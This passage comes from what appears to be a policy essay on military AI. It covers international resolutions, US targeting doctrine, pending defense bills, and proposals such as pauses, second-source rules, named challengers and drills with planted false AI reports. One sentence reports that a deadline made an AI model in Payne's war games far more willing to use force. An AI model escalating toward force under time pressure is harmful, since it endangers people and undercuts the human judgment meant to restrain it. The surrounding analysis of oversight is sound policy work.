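In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They have a point, since the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament. A system that quickly recognized a falling rocket body as harmless, for example, could give a president more time. RSIS reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and that Pakistan wanted the text to cover more kinds of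 risk and to recognize differences in how states manage their nuclear systems.

The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that year, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the U.S. delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology." Neither resolution would have created such a regime, but Washington was objecting to what they might lead to. It would probably oppose an international rule on waiting times for the same reason.

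### Rules for conventional force

Most of these promises would not apply to boarding a ship or bombing a building, because neither involves a nuclear weapon. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under one provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias."

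This provision could help people make better use of the time they have, though it wouldn't give them more. It covers those who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it. However, it calls for training without calling for any check that the training works, so an annual slideshow would arguably satisfy it. It may also miss the people who most need the training, because a commander who reads an unlabeled AI-written report has not knowingly approved the use of AI.

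US targeting doctrine does more to slow a decision. Kane and Chaudhry explain that before a commander approves a strike, staff must positively identify the target, weigh the likely civilian harm against military necessity and obtain a legal review. These steps take time if staff do them properly, but a hurried staff can do each one badly. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If the twenty people who ran it for the 18th Airborne Corps split that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

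The best-known example of rushed review is Israel's Lavender system. A +972 Magazine investigation, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, reported that the system flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. Officers reportedly estimated an error rate of 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Israel's military disputes parts of this account. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second figure was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the problem was the threshold commanders chose, and more time per target would have changed little unless they also raised it.

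### What Congress and the Pentagon are considering

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase. Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026. That month, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would make the phrase more specific. The bill would require that operators have ways to intervene or shut a system down, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not its use to choose nuclear targets.

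Its most useful provision for dealing with false reports may be a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A count of such errors would help commanders decide how much evidence to demand, although the record would not have delayed the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. It's unclear whether the provision would cover an office chatbot that an analyst used to write a report.

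Other proposals concern who decides or who knows about AI's role:

- A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander, and covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets as well as to attack them, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*.
- Jacobs (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that every Pentagon report or briefing to Congress disclose any use of generative AI. Lawmakers would then learn something that the officers planning to board the ship apparently were not told.
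- A provision described in Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* would reserve missile defense decisions for federal employees and the armed forces. It would keep contractors from making them but give nobody extra seconds.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Liang describes the House text as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. All of these AI proposals predate CNN's revelation of the ship incident in September. No bill or Pentagon order since then seems to require commanders to wait or get a second source before acting on AI-generated intelligence.

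Passing a law may not be enough either. Congress had already authorized a testing environment, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed its deadlines and set up none of the three. International rule-making is also slow. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a goal of developing regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to limits, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

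A rule that makes leaders wait slows their decisions, and its supporters should be willing to defend that delay. Supporters of stricter rules instead deny that the rules would slow the military down. The sponsors of one Democratic bill wrote that human oversight "is not a brake on adoption," according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). They may be right about adoption, since officers are more likely to use AI tools they trust.

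### Would a compulsory pause work?

A compulsory pause would forbid the use of force for a set time after an alarming report, unless an attack was under way. Its main advantage is that nobody would need the courage to ask for more time. It would also weaken the claim that a leader must decide immediately. But a pause helps only if someone uses it to check the report. During the Gulf of Tonkin crisis, eight hours passed between President Johnson's approval of the strikes and the aircraft taking off, and nobody resolved the doubts about the intercepts.

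The exception for attacks is also hard to write. A narrow one may force crews to wait while missiles approach, but under a broad one officials can describe almost any threat as imminent. The end of the pause could also become a deadline, and a deadline made one AI model in Payne's games far more willing to use force.

A better rule might require the pause just before the last step that can't be undone. Aircraft could take off and a boarding team could get ready, but nobody would board until a named person had compared the report with its sources. The delay would last as long as the check, perhaps twenty minutes for a cargo list. The rule would be safer in a statute than in a Pentagon order, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't in statute. Even then, a president might argue that Congress can't limit a commander in chief in this way.

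### A second source before force

After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command had to wait for a second source, either NORAD's assessment or direct sensor data, before preparing its bombers. A similar rule for AI-generated intelligence would need to define a source by where its information came from. Otherwise an office could satisfy the rule with the outputs of two chatbots given the same intercept.

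A strict version of the rule would block some good decisions. Suppose a report is 60 percent likely to be true because it comes from a trusted informant with a long record, and no other source exists. If acting on a false report loses 100 points and failing to act on a true one loses 200, the expected loss is 40 from acting and 120 from holding back, so the rule would add 80 points to the expected loss. A sensible exception would let a leader act on one source after signing a statement that there is only one. Signing would take a minute and make it harder for the leader to claim later that the evidence had looked stronger.

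### A named challenger

A challenger is someone whose job is to argue that the report is false. It would help to name this person before a crisis and give them access to the raw material. The challenger needs the authority to delay a decision briefly but probably not to veto it, because one stubborn officer could then block the response to a real attack.

Assigning people to raise objections has limits. In experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. Israel's military intelligence created a unit to challenge its assumptions after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Leaders can start to treat the objections as a ritual. Challengers who can lose their jobs or clearances for unwelcome answers will probably object only to small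 things, so the role is worth little unless they are protected from dismissal.

### Drills with false AI reports

Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice. Intelligence agencies and military commands could similarly plant false AI-written reports among real ones. Kane and Chaudhry propose experiments that measure how carefully operators check AI at the speed of real operations. Drills using planted reports would also test the commanders and political advisers who read the finished reports.

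This proposal has the best chance of countering the carelessness that accurate machines encourage, because an analyst who expects a planted error every month has a good reason to keep checking. Drills would also show what share of false reports a staff catches, which nobody knows now. If a staff caught only six of twenty planted reports, its commander would know that human review gave little assurance. Drills could test the other rules too, by showing whether a staff with a challenger or a pause catches more false reports than one without.

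Checking false reports planted in drills takes time away from checking real ones, and officers who see too many may start to dismiss true warnings as tests. To measure this effect, the drills should include true but surprising reports that the staff ought to accept. The false reports must also stay inside the exercise, and a controller must be able to withdraw them at once, because NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began with its own test data.
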